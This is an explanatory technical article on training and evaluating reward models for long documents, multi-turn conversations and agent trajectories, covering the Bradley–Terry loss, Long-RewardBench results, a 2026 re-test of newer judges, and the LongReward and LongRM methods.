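# Reward models applied to multi-turn dialogue, long contexts and agent trajectories

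## How reward models are trained, and what changes when the input is long

A reward model scores or ranks the outputs of a language model. It stands in for human judgment in training, in choosing among candidate answers, and in evaluation, where asking a person every time would cost too much. The language model or agent that produces the outputs is called the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy is then trained to produce answers that score highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes this pipeline, though the paper is better known for a method that skips the separate reward model. The pipeline penalizes the policy for drifting too far from its starting version, because a reward model is accurate only on outputs similar to those it was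 trained on.

Most methods for training reward models were developed for short exchanges, with one question and two answers. Developers now want scores for answers about very long documents, for whole conversations, and for the records of agents that call tools dozens of times. A reward model trained on short exchanges may not be able to score these longer inputs, and the standard training loss gives a reason to doubt that it can.

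Three kinds of reward model are in common use. A scalar reward model reads one candidate and returns one number. It is usually a language model whose next-word prediction layer has been replaced with a linear layer that has a single output. A generative reward model is a language model trained to write a judgment, often with reasoning, about one or more candidates. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, describes the output as natural-language critiques that serve as reward signals. An LLM judge is a general large language model prompted to act as a reward model, without special training.

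Scalar reward models avoid two problems that *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) found when it asked generative models to score several answers one at a time. The generative models often gave different answers the same score, and three judges that other developers had fine-tuned returned unusable output in 47% to 74% of cases when asked for scores. Asking generative models to pick the best answer worked better.

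### From comparisons to scores

A rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is better, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Training data therefore consist mostly of preference pairs: a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

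P(y⁺ beats y⁻, given x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ, the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

If both answers score the same, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, with larger adjustments when the order is wrong.

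The usual test is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model ranks the candidate with the better label higher. Random guessing would score 50%. Testers compare the two scores from a scalar model, but show an LLM judge both candidates and ask it to choose one. In *ToolRM*, an IBM paper on scoring tool calls, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) randomise the order of the candidates so that a judge's position bias does not skew the result.

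Best-of-N sampling, which is used both to apply reward models and to test them, draws N candidates and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If one of four candidates is good, random choice picks it 25% of the time. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) found in *RewardBench 2* that accuracy on their benchmark correlates highly with how well a reward model works downstream. For RLHF, though, they conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, because the details of the training set-up also matter.

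A trajectory is the full record of an agent's attempt at a task, including user messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. Each action the agent takes is a step; in a conversation, the unit is a turn. An outcome reward model gives one score to the finished attempt, while a process reward model scores each intermediate step. For maths problems, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal outcome score as the probability that the whole solution is correct given the question, and the ideal process score as the probability that the first k steps are correct.

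Process labels take more work to collect because somebody has to judge every step. Outcome labels are easier to collect and match the way users react ("this answer is helpful"), but Agarwal and colleagues note that they do not guarantee that each step was sound. The underlying problem is credit assignment, which means deciding how much each step or turn contributed to the final result. One way to avoid hand labels is to restart the policy from a given step and let it run to the end of the task. Each run is called a rollout, and the average result over many rollouts estimates the step's value. AgentPRM, a method for training agents, learns step values from rollouts.

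### What the training pairs contain

*HelpSteer3-Preference*, by Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA, is a carefully collected human dataset of 40,476 comparisons, each judged by three to five people on a scale from "much better" to "much worse". The context before the replies averages 3.5 turns and may not exceed 2,000 words. Annotators compared only the last assistant turn. Language models wrote the earlier assistant turns, and the dataset has no labels for their quality.

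Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *MUSIC* that widely used preference sets, including the Skywork data, contain mostly single-turn pairs or multi-turn pairs that differ only in the final turn. Such pairs are common because comparing two long conversations that differ subtly in several places takes an annotator far more time than comparing two replies. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) find in *TURNWISE* that open recipes for training the policies themselves also rely primarily on single-turn data. Preference pairs are no longer obviously in short supply. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a set of 40 million, 26 million of them curated, but a large set can still lack pairs that differ across several turns.

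Li and colleagues also discard conversations longer than 2,048 tokens, the longest input their training run accepts. Tokens are the pieces of words that language models process, and 2,048 of them come to roughly 1,500 English words. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, applies the same limit to the prompt plus one reply, to avoid the noise that truncated text would add. The limit depends on available resources. A different paper also titled *ToolRM* (2025), on agentic tool use, allows prompts of 16,384 tokens and responses of 4,096, and gives limited resources as the reason for stopping there.

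### Why the loss does not fix the score of earlier turns

Take a conversation with a history h, meaning everything up to and including the last user message, and two candidate last replies. Suppose the score splits into two parts:

r(h, y) = f(h) + g(y, given h)

The term f scores how the conversation has gone so far, and g scores the last reply in the light of it. The loss depends only on the difference between the two candidates' scores:

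[ f(h) + g(y⁺, given h) ] − [ f(h) + g(y⁻, given h) ] = g(y⁺, given h) − g(y⁻, given h)

The history term cancels, so changing f doesn't change the loss. Pairs whose two sides share a history therefore provide no training signal about f, no matter how many there are.

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and state as a lemma that equivalent functions imply the same preferences. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a paper on combining several reward models, calls the Bradley–Terry model "underdetermined" for this reason. This matters little in single-turn work, because the prompt is whatever the user typed and nobody needs to score it. In a last-turn pair, however, the prompt includes every earlier reply by the policy, so the comparison doesn't determine how to score those replies, which are most of the behaviour that somebody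 wants to evaluate.

For example, suppose the two last replies have g = 2.0 and g = 0.8. With f = 0.5, the scores are 2.5 and 1.3, so the gap is 1.2, the predicted preference for the first reply is 77% and the loss is 0.26. With f = −40, the scores fall to −38.0 and −39.2, but the gap, the predicted preference and the loss stay the same.

For the second example, compare two whole conversations. In conversation A the assistant respects the user's nut allergy throughout and ends with a plain reply, g = 1.0. In conversation B it twice suggests recipes with almonds and ends with a more polished reply, g = 1.5. Three reward models share the same g and differ only in f:

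| Reward model | f for A | f for B | Score of A | Score of B | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards the careful history | 2 | −1 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 92% |
| Gives every history zero | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 38% |
| Rewards the careless history | −1 | 2 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 3% |

All three have identical loss on a training set of last-turn pairs and identical accuracy on a benchmark of such pairs.

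This is harmless for some uses. Rafailov and colleagues' second lemma shows that equivalent reward functions lead to the same optimal policy in RLHF, provided that the candidates answer the same prompt. Best-of-N over the next reply is also safe because the candidates share a prompt. Problems arise when the candidates have different histories, as when a developer ranks complete conversations, picks the best of several agent trajectories, or scores one conversation turn by turn to find where it went wrong.

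A common method for setting the free constant does not make it reflect the quality of the history. *Helping or Herding?* adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which sets the constant so that scores from different reward models are comparable. Agarwal and colleagues use the same penalty. In the split above, the penalty is zero when f equals minus the average of the two g values, so for replies with g values of 2.0 and 0.8 it pulls f towards −1.4, however good or bad the earlier turns were.

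Any score can be written as f plus g, but a real network may not compute the two separately, because the same weights process every turn. A reward model that has learned to mark down a last reply for ignoring an allergy may well mark down the same fault two turns earlier, which would make f sensible even though no label trained it directly. It may not do so if it has learned to score whatever comes at the end of the text. The argument shows that the training data don't determine how a model scores earlier turns, but the model may still score them well. Only tests on pairs with different histories can settle whether a given model does.

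### Ranking replies without reading the context

The g term, the score of the last reply given its history, has a related weakness. It should depend on the history, but both replies in a normal pair respond to the same prompt and are on topic, so surface features are often enough to rank them. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if 80% of preferred replies are the longer ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, without using the prompt.

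The remedy is to add training pairs with replies taken from other prompts. A reply that belongs to the prompt is labelled better than one that does not, and two replies that both belong elsewhere are labelled a tie, however long or well formatted either is. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. The added pairs teach a model to check that a reply fits its prompt. They probably teach it less about whether a reply contradicts something the user said six turns ago, because a reply borrowed from an unrelated prompt is easy to spot. A near-miss negative, which is a worse candidate built to look almost like the better one, is harder to reject without reading the context.

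Xu and colleagues tested for the shortcut by removing the question from the input to maths reward models, leaving only the worked solution. The scores changed little. In a best-of-16 test with a small reward model, average accuracy over four maths benchmarks was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% with no selection. Removing the first half of the solution lowered accuracy more, to 65.5%.

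These differences are all small, and part of the result may arise because a worked solution usually repeats the numbers in the question. The question also affected the scores, which shifted more when Xu and colleagues replaced its numbers with random ones than when they deleted it. But an answer about a long contract repeats almost none of the contract, so a reward model that relies on the answer alone can miss much more.

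### Four ways an input can be long

"Long input" can mean several different things, and a reward model that copes with one may fail on another.

The context can be long while the reply stays short, as when a user asks one question about a large file. The reward model then has to find the few relevant passages and check the reply's faithfulness, meaning whether the context supports its claims. It also has to distinguish the reply from the context. For example, the safety-scoring instructions in *LongRM* (2025), a paper on reward models for long contexts, state that the context may contain offensive or dangerous material and that the score must concern only the reply.

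The reply itself can also be long. *Long-form RewardBench* contains replies of mostly 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but its preferred maths solutions average 6,182, about three times a truncation limit of 2,048 tokens, not counting the prompt. Huang and colleagues planted single errors at different places in replies of different lengths. The accuracy of generative reward models depended on both the position of the error and the length of the reply. Scalar models lost less accuracy as replies grew longer, though position still mattered. On long maths solutions, however, the best generative model reached 90% and most scalar models only about 70%, presumably because checking a derivation takes reasoning and a scalar model outputs only a score. Language models supplied the preference labels for everything except the maths, so the rest of the benchmark partly measures agreement with other model judges.

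Reward models trained on ordinary preference data may learn little about judging the later parts of a reply. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that reward models trained on replies cut to 40% or 50% of their tokens did about as well as models trained on the full text, and only slightly worse at 25% or 33%. In those datasets, the opening of a reply seems to be enough to predict which one people chose, but it would not be enough to judge a report whose mistake is on the last page.

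Extra turns also lengthen an input, but part of the added text is the policy's own earlier output. Ten turns may contain fewer tokens than one web page, so even when the whole conversation easily fits in the reward model's context window, the model can fail to detect that the reply in turn nine breaks a promise made in turn two. The cancellation problem is a failure of this kind.

Agent trajectories also contain tool outputs, such as search results, error messages, database rows and file contents. Neither the user nor the policy wrote this text, and much of it is irrelevant. The evaluator has to separate what the agent did from what the tools returned. A call may fail because the agent made a bad request or because the server was down, and a claim in the final answer may rest on one line in the middle of a long listing. An agent trajectory often combines all of these kinds of length, so a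 single accuracy figure for "long inputs" is hard to interpret.

### When the policy itself gets worse

Low scores late in a conversation may be accurate because the policy's answers got worse, or the answers may be fine and the reward model may have failed to track the conversation.

Policies get worse when a task is spread over several turns. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4, 414 tasks in tool use, coding, database queries and school maths. The models' average accuracy was 91.73% when the whole task came in one message and 55.43% when the same information was spread over several turns. It fell to 51.00% when the user also asked two clarifying questions that changed nothing, to 49.88% when the user proposed a change and then accepted it, and to 47.37% when the user proposed the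 same change and then withdrew it. The losses varied by type of task. DeepSeek's V4-Flash dropped only from 98% to 95% on code, but from about 93% to 36% on database queries.

These figures reflect only the policy's performance, because task-specific checks, not a reward model, scored the final answers. In *TURNWISE*, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare each model's reply at the end of a conversation with its own reply to the same request without the preceding conversation. GPT-5 Chat's conversational replies won only 40.2% of the time. The conversations were under about 4,700 tokens to keep long-context problems from affecting the result, but the figure also reflects any weakness in GPT-4.1's judgments.

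Measuring an evaluator requires the opposite design, in which the transcripts and their labels stay fixed while the reward model or the amount of text it reads varies. The labels must come from a more reliable source than the evaluator being tested, because generative reward models and LLM judges are also language models and may share the policy's weaknesses. Chen and colleagues found that the models' new errors often contained content the user had rejected or replaced. They did not test judges, but if a judge made the same mistake while reading the same conversation, it would approve the policy's wrong answer and mark down a correct one.

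## Long-RewardBench: scoring answers about long documents

A team at Soochow University published Long-RewardBench with *LongRM* in October 2025. The benchmark's labels come from reference answers, not from another model reading the same long context. The team took questions, long contexts and correct answers from existing long-context test sets, had several language models answer the questions, and scored each answer against the reference with an automatic metric. The reward model receives the question, the context and the candidate answers, but not the reference.

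The benchmark has 1,900 items: 522 on answering questions about documents, 429 on summarisation, 390 on citing sources, 197 on code, 162 on learning from examples in the prompt, 140 on safety and 60 on maths. Context lengths run from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, the upper end being roughly the length of a novel. In 1,000 items, the reward model picks the better of two answers and explains its choice. In the other 900, it ranks two, three or four answers. The paper calls this format Best-of-N, although the reward model has to rank all the answers, not just find the best.

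Half of the 1,000 pairs contain answers from two different models. In the other half, one model wrote both answers, but for one of them the team added 4K to 8K tokens of distracting text to the input or cut 4K to 32K tokens of context. For some questions, they removed the documents that held the answer. This is a good way to make hard pairs, because a model that never saw the relevant passage can still write a fluent, on-topic answer, and a judge has to check the context to spot the problem.

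The metrics are a weaker part of the design. ROUGE-L scores summaries by how much of the reference's wording they reproduce in the same order. The better answer in a pair typically scores 40% to 80% higher than the worse one. Scores of 0.30 and 0.20 fall within that range, but a reader could still prefer the lower-scoring summary if it made the same points in different words. The paper reports no check of the labels against human judgment. This problem should matter less for maths questions, which have a definite answer.

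### Accuracy as the context grows

Before running the full benchmark, the team tested how the accuracy of four generative judges changes with length. Two were general models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B, and two were fine-tuned for judging, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B and Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B. The test used two tasks, single-document question answering and synthetic reasoning, with 150 pairs in each of seven length intervals up to 128K.

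Under 1K tokens, most of the four judges did well, and Skywork-Critic-70B reached nearly 100% on document questions. At 4K all four were below 50%, and none recovered consistently at greater lengths. *LongRM* describes accuracy beyond 4K as "near-random". At 128K only Skywork-Critic-70B was above 50%, by a small margin, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning task. Size didn't help much, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 performed about as well as the 70-billion-parameter models.

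With 150 pairs the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so a score of 45% is compatible with guessing. A score of 0% is not. The fall at 4K is also much less visible in the full benchmark, where pairwise accuracy by context length was as follows (in per cent):

| Context | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Skywork-Critic-8B | Con-J-Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
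| 4K | 74.9 | 61.4 | 57.9 | 59.5 | 65.4 | 44.0 |
| 8K | 59.7 | 57.1 | 49.0 | 58.1 | 55.0 | 13.6 |
| 16K | 44.5 | 59.6 | 57.5 | 60.5 | 27.4 | 0 |
| 32K | 32.8 | 64.2 | 56.5 | 52.0 | 16.8 | 0 |
| 64K | 45.7 | 69.8 | 64.7 | 59.0 | 19.0 | 0 |
| 128K | 36.5 | 80.8 | 80.9 | 42.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

Llama-3.3-70B, one of the four judges in the length study, got three quarters of the 4K pairs right on Long-RewardBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B did best at 128K, the opposite of what one would expect from the length study.

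Part of the explanation is that the mix of tasks changes with length. Safety accounts for 107 of the 445 items at 4K and none above 16K, and there are no citation items at 128K. Questions about a single document increase from 17 of the 445 items at 4K to 119 of the 265 at 128K. Gemini scored 37.9% on safety pairs and 65.4% on document questions, so the change in tasks would raise its accuracy at longer lengths even if length itself had no effect. The length study held the task fixed, so it is better evidence about the effect of length, but it covers only two tasks.

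### How the judges failed

The team read the outputs and found two common problems. In the first, the judge did not follow the required output format, or gave a verdict that ignored the context. In the second, the judge's explanation contradicted its verdict, for example when it argued for one answer and then chose the other. The team concludes that these models may already be able to judge long inputs, but often fail to follow the instructions or to give a verdict that matches their analysis. The team's training method, LongRM, targets both problems.

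Extending the context window did not fix this. The team extended Con-J-Qwen2-7B, a judge with a 32K window, to 128K in two ways, by rescaling the model's encoding of token positions and by fine-tuning on long inputs. Both improved accuracy somewhat on long contexts but lowered it considerably on the short pairs of RewardBench. At 128K, the judges also showed a strong bias related to length.

The attention analysis is meant to show what goes wrong inside the model, using a synthetic task whose context contains supporting facts, misleading facts and filler. One measure counts how many supporting tokens are among the most attended as the model writes its answer. The other multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the loss to estimate how much that connection affects the prediction.

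The supporting facts scored as influential on the gradient measure, but the attention measure showed that the model attended too little to them and too much to irrelevant text. This is consistent with judges overlooking the passage that matters. The evidence is only correlational, because nobody redirected the attention and checked whether the verdicts improved, and it does little to explain outputs that contained no usable verdict.

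### What a score below 50% means

Accuracy on these pairs depends on three things. Let v be the share of items on which the judge gives a usable verdict, a the share of those verdicts that are truly right, and e the share of labels that are wrong. If label errors are random and unusable outputs count as wrong, then

measured accuracy = v × [ a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e ]

A judge that always answers but guesses has v = 1 and a = 0.5, and it scores 50% whatever e is. A perfect judge scores 85% if 15% of the labels are wrong. So random label errors can lower a competent judge's score towards 50%, but they can't lower it any further. A judge can score well below 50% only if it fails to give usable verdicts or systematically disagrees with the labels.

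The 0% scores are almost certainly of the first kind. To choose the worse answer in every pair, a judge would have to tell the two answers apart perfectly. Gemma-2-27B has a context window of about 8K tokens, and its accuracy falls to zero at 16K. Con-J-Qwen2-7B falls to 0.8% at 128K, four times the length of its window. These scores are a reason not to use the models at those lengths, but they are not evidence about which answers the models prefer.

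Scores in between are harder to interpret. Llama-3.3-70B's 36.5% at 128K could mean that it gave usable verdicts on 73% of the pairs but was guessing, or that it gave usable verdicts on half of them and was right on 73% of those. In the first case the model can't judge long documents, while in the second it mostly needs a more reliable output format. *LongRM* doesn't report the share of invalid outputs, which would show which case applies.

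The ranking items give more evidence that format matters. Ranking two answers amounts to picking the better one, yet Skywork-Critic-8B scored between 49% and 60% on the pairwise tasks and 0% on ranking two. Huang and colleagues had a similar result with the same model on their benchmark of long replies. When they asked it to select the best of several candidates, 68.8% of its outputs were invalid, compared with 7.9% for Selene-Mini-8B, another judge that appears in both benchmarks. They attribute Skywork-Critic's failures to fine-tuning on pairwise choices, which they say leaves such judges able to handle little else.

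Format can't explain everything, though. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is a scalar model, so it has no output format to get wrong. Its pairwise accuracy is about 72% when weighted by the number of items, but it scored only 41.0% on the 300 items that involve ranking two answers. Random guessing would score that low about once in a thousand tries, and a model that simply failed to use the context should score near 50%. More likely, the metric and the reward model give higher scores to different kinds of answer in this part of the benchmark, perhaps because the reward model scores fuller replies higher and these share less wording with the reference.

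Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable model in the comparison, averaged 40.9% across pairwise comparison and ranking, against a stated chance level of 37.5%. It did modestly better than chance on the pairwise items, getting about 59% right where chance is 50%. It did slightly worse than chance on ranking, scoring 39.1%, 14.4% and 8.6% for two, three and four candidates, an average of 20.7% where chance is 23.6%.

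The chance levels of 50%, 16.7% and 4.2% for the ranking items are correct if a ranking counts only when the whole order is right, but the paper's appendix describes a rule that gives partial credit for each candidate in the right position. Under that rule, guessing would earn 50%, 33% and 25%, and the overall chance level would be about 43%, which is above Gemini's average. The gap between 40.9 and 37.5 is therefore not a reliable measure.

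The two scalar models in the paper averaged 47.6% and 50.1%, higher than any generative judge without the team's extra training. The term "near-random" fits some generative judges on some tasks and lengths, but not reward models in general. "Unusable" is a better word for the lowest scores.

### The November 2026 re-test

In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested newer judges on a subset of the benchmark. The paper focuses mainly on decision models, which take a text and a question with fixed answer options and return a probability for each option without generating any text. TypeSafe's Jev was the first model marketed as a decision model. The comparison also includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as conventional LLM judges.

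The subset has 243 pairs with contexts from 4K to 64K, and none at 128K. GPT-5.6 got 82.7% right with reasoning and 81.3% without. Haiku 5.5 reached 73.0%, Opus 5.5 71.8% and Jev 70.8%.

One of the decision models, the 4-billion-parameter Kev-4B, rejects inputs above 65,536 tokens and could not score 27 of the pairs. Subramanian counts these as errors in the overall figures and also gives results by length for the 216 pairs that Kev-4B could read (in per cent):

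| Context | GPT-5.6, reasoning | GPT-5.6, no reasoning | Opus 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Jev | Kev-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K (59 pairs) | 84.7 | 83.1 | 79.7 | 72.9 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| 8K (59) | 84.7 | 84.7 | 71.2 | 76.3 | 66.1 | 59.3 |
| 16K (48) | 77.1 | 72.9 | 64.6 | 75.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 |
| 32K (41) | 80.5 | 80.5 | 73.2 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 56.1 |
| 64K (9) | 77.8 | 88.9 | 66.7 | 55.6 | 77.8 | 44.4 |
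| All 216 | 81.9 | 81.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| All 243 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 71.8 | 73.0 | 70.8 | 55.6 |

GPT-5.6's score barely changes when the 27 pairs are left out, so they were too long for Kev-4B but not especially hard. The 64K row has too few pairs to be useful. The full subset has 17 pairs at that length and the table has nine, so the 11-point gap between GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning is a difference of one pair.

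GPT-5.6's scores don't collapse at lengths up to 32K, but those of the smallest model, Kev-4B, still do. Kev-4B matches the larger judges at 4K, then loses almost 19 points at 8K. Jev trails GPT-5.6 (without reasoning) by 5 points at 4K and by almost 20 at 32K. Subramanian suggests finding the relevant passages first and giving only those to a small decision model.

It is uncertain how much of the improvement since 2025 comes from better reading, because the set-up changed too. The generative judges in the re-test had to output only a verdict and a probability, while the original benchmark also required an explanation. Across the whole study, fewer than 1% of the calls to each of these judges failed or returned invalid output. Still, the scores at different lengths suggest that reading improved. In the original test, Llama-3.3-70B scored 74.9% at 4K, not far from the newer models, but only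 32.8% at 32K. GPT-5.6 scored 80.5% at 32K in the re-test. The two tests used different samples of pairs, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

Counting unusable answers as wrong can make a decision model with a small context window look like a worse judge than it is. d1-ultra, which has a 32K window, rejected or failed on 92 of the 243 pairs. It was right on 73.8% of the pairs it answered but only 45.9% of all pairs, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Clef-flash failed on 72 pairs and got only 43.9% of the rest right, so it was a poor judge of these documents even when it answered.

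The labels may now limit the best scores. GPT-5.6 with reasoning missed 15% of the pairs at 4K, a length it handles well elsewhere, and did no worse at 8K. On JudgeBench, which tests judging whether answers are correct, GPT-5.6 scored 93.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 94.7%, but Opus was 11 points behind on Long-RewardBench. Opus may be worse at judging long inputs, or it may disagree more often with labels that reward overlap with a reference. Finding out would require checking the disputed pairs by hand. Both models also saw each Long-RewardBench pair in only one order, although on JudgeBench swapping the answers changed under 3% of their verdicts when they reasoned first.

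### Whether the evidence is in the input, and where

A judge of long documents should have an advantage over one that must rely on memory, because the text contains everything it needs. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, found this pattern in decision models on a benchmark of 11,257 mostly multiple-choice questions. The models were most competitive with generative ones when the input contained the evidence, and fell behind in medicine, finance and law, where they needed specialist knowledge. Jev's overall accuracy was 78.4%, close to the 79.9% and 80.9% of two GPT-6 models answering without reasoning.

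However, Duan and colleagues aimed to keep inputs within about 20K tokens. In Subramanian's re-test, the evidence was also in the input, and Jev trailed GPT-5.6 by about 10 points overall. Having the evidence in the input seems to be enough when the input is short, but less so when the model must first find it among tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens.

Neither *LongRM* nor Subramanian reports accuracy by the position of the evidence, so the length tables can't show whether evidence is harder to use at the start, in the middle or at the end of a document. To find out, a developer would need to move the same passage to different positions in the same document and leave everything else unchanged.

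### Long replies are a different problem

The planted-error test by Huang and colleagues was controlled in this way, but it varied the position of errors in replies, not of evidence in documents. Results on their benchmark, Long-form RewardBench, differ too much from results on long documents for either to substitute for the other. In a long reply, the reward model has to judge all of the text and check whether page five agrees with page two.

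The benchmark covers question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and maths. Except in maths, each item has one better reply and three worse ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. GPT-4o wrote the scoring criteria and applied them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then had to confirm that the chosen reply was better than the other three.

Scalar models did well. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, with only 3 billion parameters, had the highest overall score at 74.9%, just ahead of GPT-4.1 at 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 at 74.4%. It scored 87.5% on question answering but 57.3% on answers based on retrieved documents, where Claude Opus 4 scored 71.9%. The retrieved-document task is the closest to Long-RewardBench, since the reply has to agree with a supplied text.

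Reply length may also have made the chosen replies easier to identify. They are longer on average in every task, and in the retrieval task they average 995 tokens, compared with 640 for the rejected replies. Huang and colleagues argue that this needn't be a bias, because detail is part of what makes a long answer good. That is reasonable, but the overall score doesn't distinguish a reward model that evaluates the text carefully from one that gives longer replies higher scores.

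They also trained both kinds of model on the same data and varied the length of the training examples. Generative models were notably more sensitive to training length, while scalar models generalised better to lengths they had not seen. This is encouraging for developers who can only train on inputs of a few thousand tokens but want to score long replies. It doesn't show that a scalar model trained on short prompts can find one relevant paragraph in a 100K-token document, because the experiment lengthened the text being judged, not the material the model had to search.

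## LongReward and LongRM: building rewards for answers grounded in long documents

A year before Long-RewardBench appeared, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024) at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI faced the problem it measures. They wanted to use reinforcement learning on models that answer questions about documents of up to 64K tokens, but people could not label enough answers at that length, and no reliable reward model existed for such documents. *LongReward* avoids this problem by never having a model judge an answer against the whole document at once.

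### LongReward: four scores from short inputs

The judge is GLM-4, a general language model with no special training for the job. It gives each answer four scores from 0 to 10, and the reward is their average.

GLM-4 assigns two of the scores, helpfulness and logicality, without using the document. The helpfulness score is based on whether the answer is relevant to the question and does what the user asked. For logicality, GLM-4 checks the answer for internal contradictions and faulty reasoning or arithmetic. In both cases the prompt includes a few scored examples, and GLM-4 writes an analysis before giving a score.

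For faithfulness, GLM-4 first breaks the answer into factual statements, roughly one per sentence. It skips sentences that only introduce or sum up. A search tool then uses each statement as a query and fetches the five most relevant pieces of the document, each 128 tokens long. GLM-4 rates the statement as fully supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), and with n statements the score is

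faithfulness = 10 × (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

where a₁ to aₙ are the ratings. An answer with six supported statements, one partly supported and one unsupported gets 10 × 6.5 / 8, or about 8.1.

Scoring completeness requires going through the entire document, since any part of it may contain information the answer left out. The method splits the document into segments of 4,096 tokens, so a 64K document gives 16 segments. GLM-4 extracts the information relevant to the question from each segment, then reads all the extracts together and scores how well the answer covers them.

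The faithfulness check works best for statements that a single passage can confirm. The judge is given at most 640 tokens of the document per statement, which is too little to confirm, for example, that a contract contains no arbitration clause. If the search misses the right passage, a true statement counts as unsupported. The method is also slow, since scoring each question and answer takes tens of calls to GLM-4.

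### Preference pairs, and a rival that never saw the document

To turn scores into training data, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question from the policy. They used the answer with the highest reward as the preferred one and the answer with the lowest as the rejected one. They trained the policy on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The questions came from GLM-4 and covered 10,000 documents of 8K to 64K tokens.

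They compared LongReward with two cheaper ways of making pairs. One used a short-context reward model that received only the question and the answer, because the document did not fit into its window. The other skipped scoring and treated GLM-4's own answer as better than the policy's. GPT-4o rated the trained policies on long-document tasks, with reference answers to hand:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | GLM-4-9B |
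|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.0 | 56.6 |
| DPO, short-context reward model | 56.2 | 59.9 |
| DPO, GLM-4's answers preferred | 56.2 | 60.5 |
| DPO, LongReward | 59.9 | 62.1 |

LongReward did best with both policies, raising scores by 5.5 points on GLM-4-9B and 4.9 on Llama. The reward model that never saw the document raised them by 3.3 and 1.2 points. Evidently, many answers to questions about documents differ in ways that can be detected without the document. But using this reward model was riskier than using LongReward, since it lowered Llama's scores on two of the four groups of tasks, including questions about a single document.

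A direct test against human judgment separates the methods more clearly. Zhang and colleagues rated answers by hand to make 464 preference pairs and checked how often each method agreed:

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Short-context reward model, no document | 58.3% |
| GLM-4 compares both answers, whole document in view | 57.1% |
| LongReward | 66.2% |
| LongReward without helpfulness | 63.1% |
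| LongReward without logicality | 62.3% |
| LongReward without faithfulness | 57.8% |
| LongReward without completeness | 57.8% |

GLM-4, given the whole document and the same four criteria, did no better than a reward model without the document. It gained 9 points when LongReward split the work into small checks. Dropping either of the two checks that use the document removed the entire advantage over the reward model without it. The 464 comparisons come from only 50 questions, so the figures are less certain than the number of comparisons suggests. LongReward's preferences still differed from human ones in a third of the comparisons.

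Scoring answers one at a time probably doesn't explain the gain by itself. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model with a million-token context window, reports that pairwise verdicts worked better than separate scores as a reward for ordinary chat, because the separate scores bunched together in about a quarter of the range. LongReward's gain more likely came from the short input to each call.

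The trained policies also wrote more. Llama's average answer went from 21.8 factual claims to 32.9, while the share that a checker found supported rose from 91.9% to 92.9%. Unsupported claims therefore rose from roughly 1.8 to 2.3 per answer. GLM-4-9B shows the same pattern, with an increase from about 1.6 to 1.8. Because the faithfulness score is a share, it doesn't penalise extra errors if enough correct claims come with them, and the completeness score encourages adding claims. Readers may still prefer the fuller answers. In a blind comparison on the 50 questions, two members of the team preferred the LongReward-trained Llama 54% of the time and the original 8% of the time, with the rest ties.

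### LongRM: why a longer window was not enough

Zhang and colleagues suggested training a smaller reward model to replace the many calls. *LongRM* describes such a model, which reads the whole document and produces a judgment in a single pass. The Soochow team designed it after two standard ways of extending the 32K window of the judge model Con-J-Qwen2-7B had made that model less accurate on short inputs.

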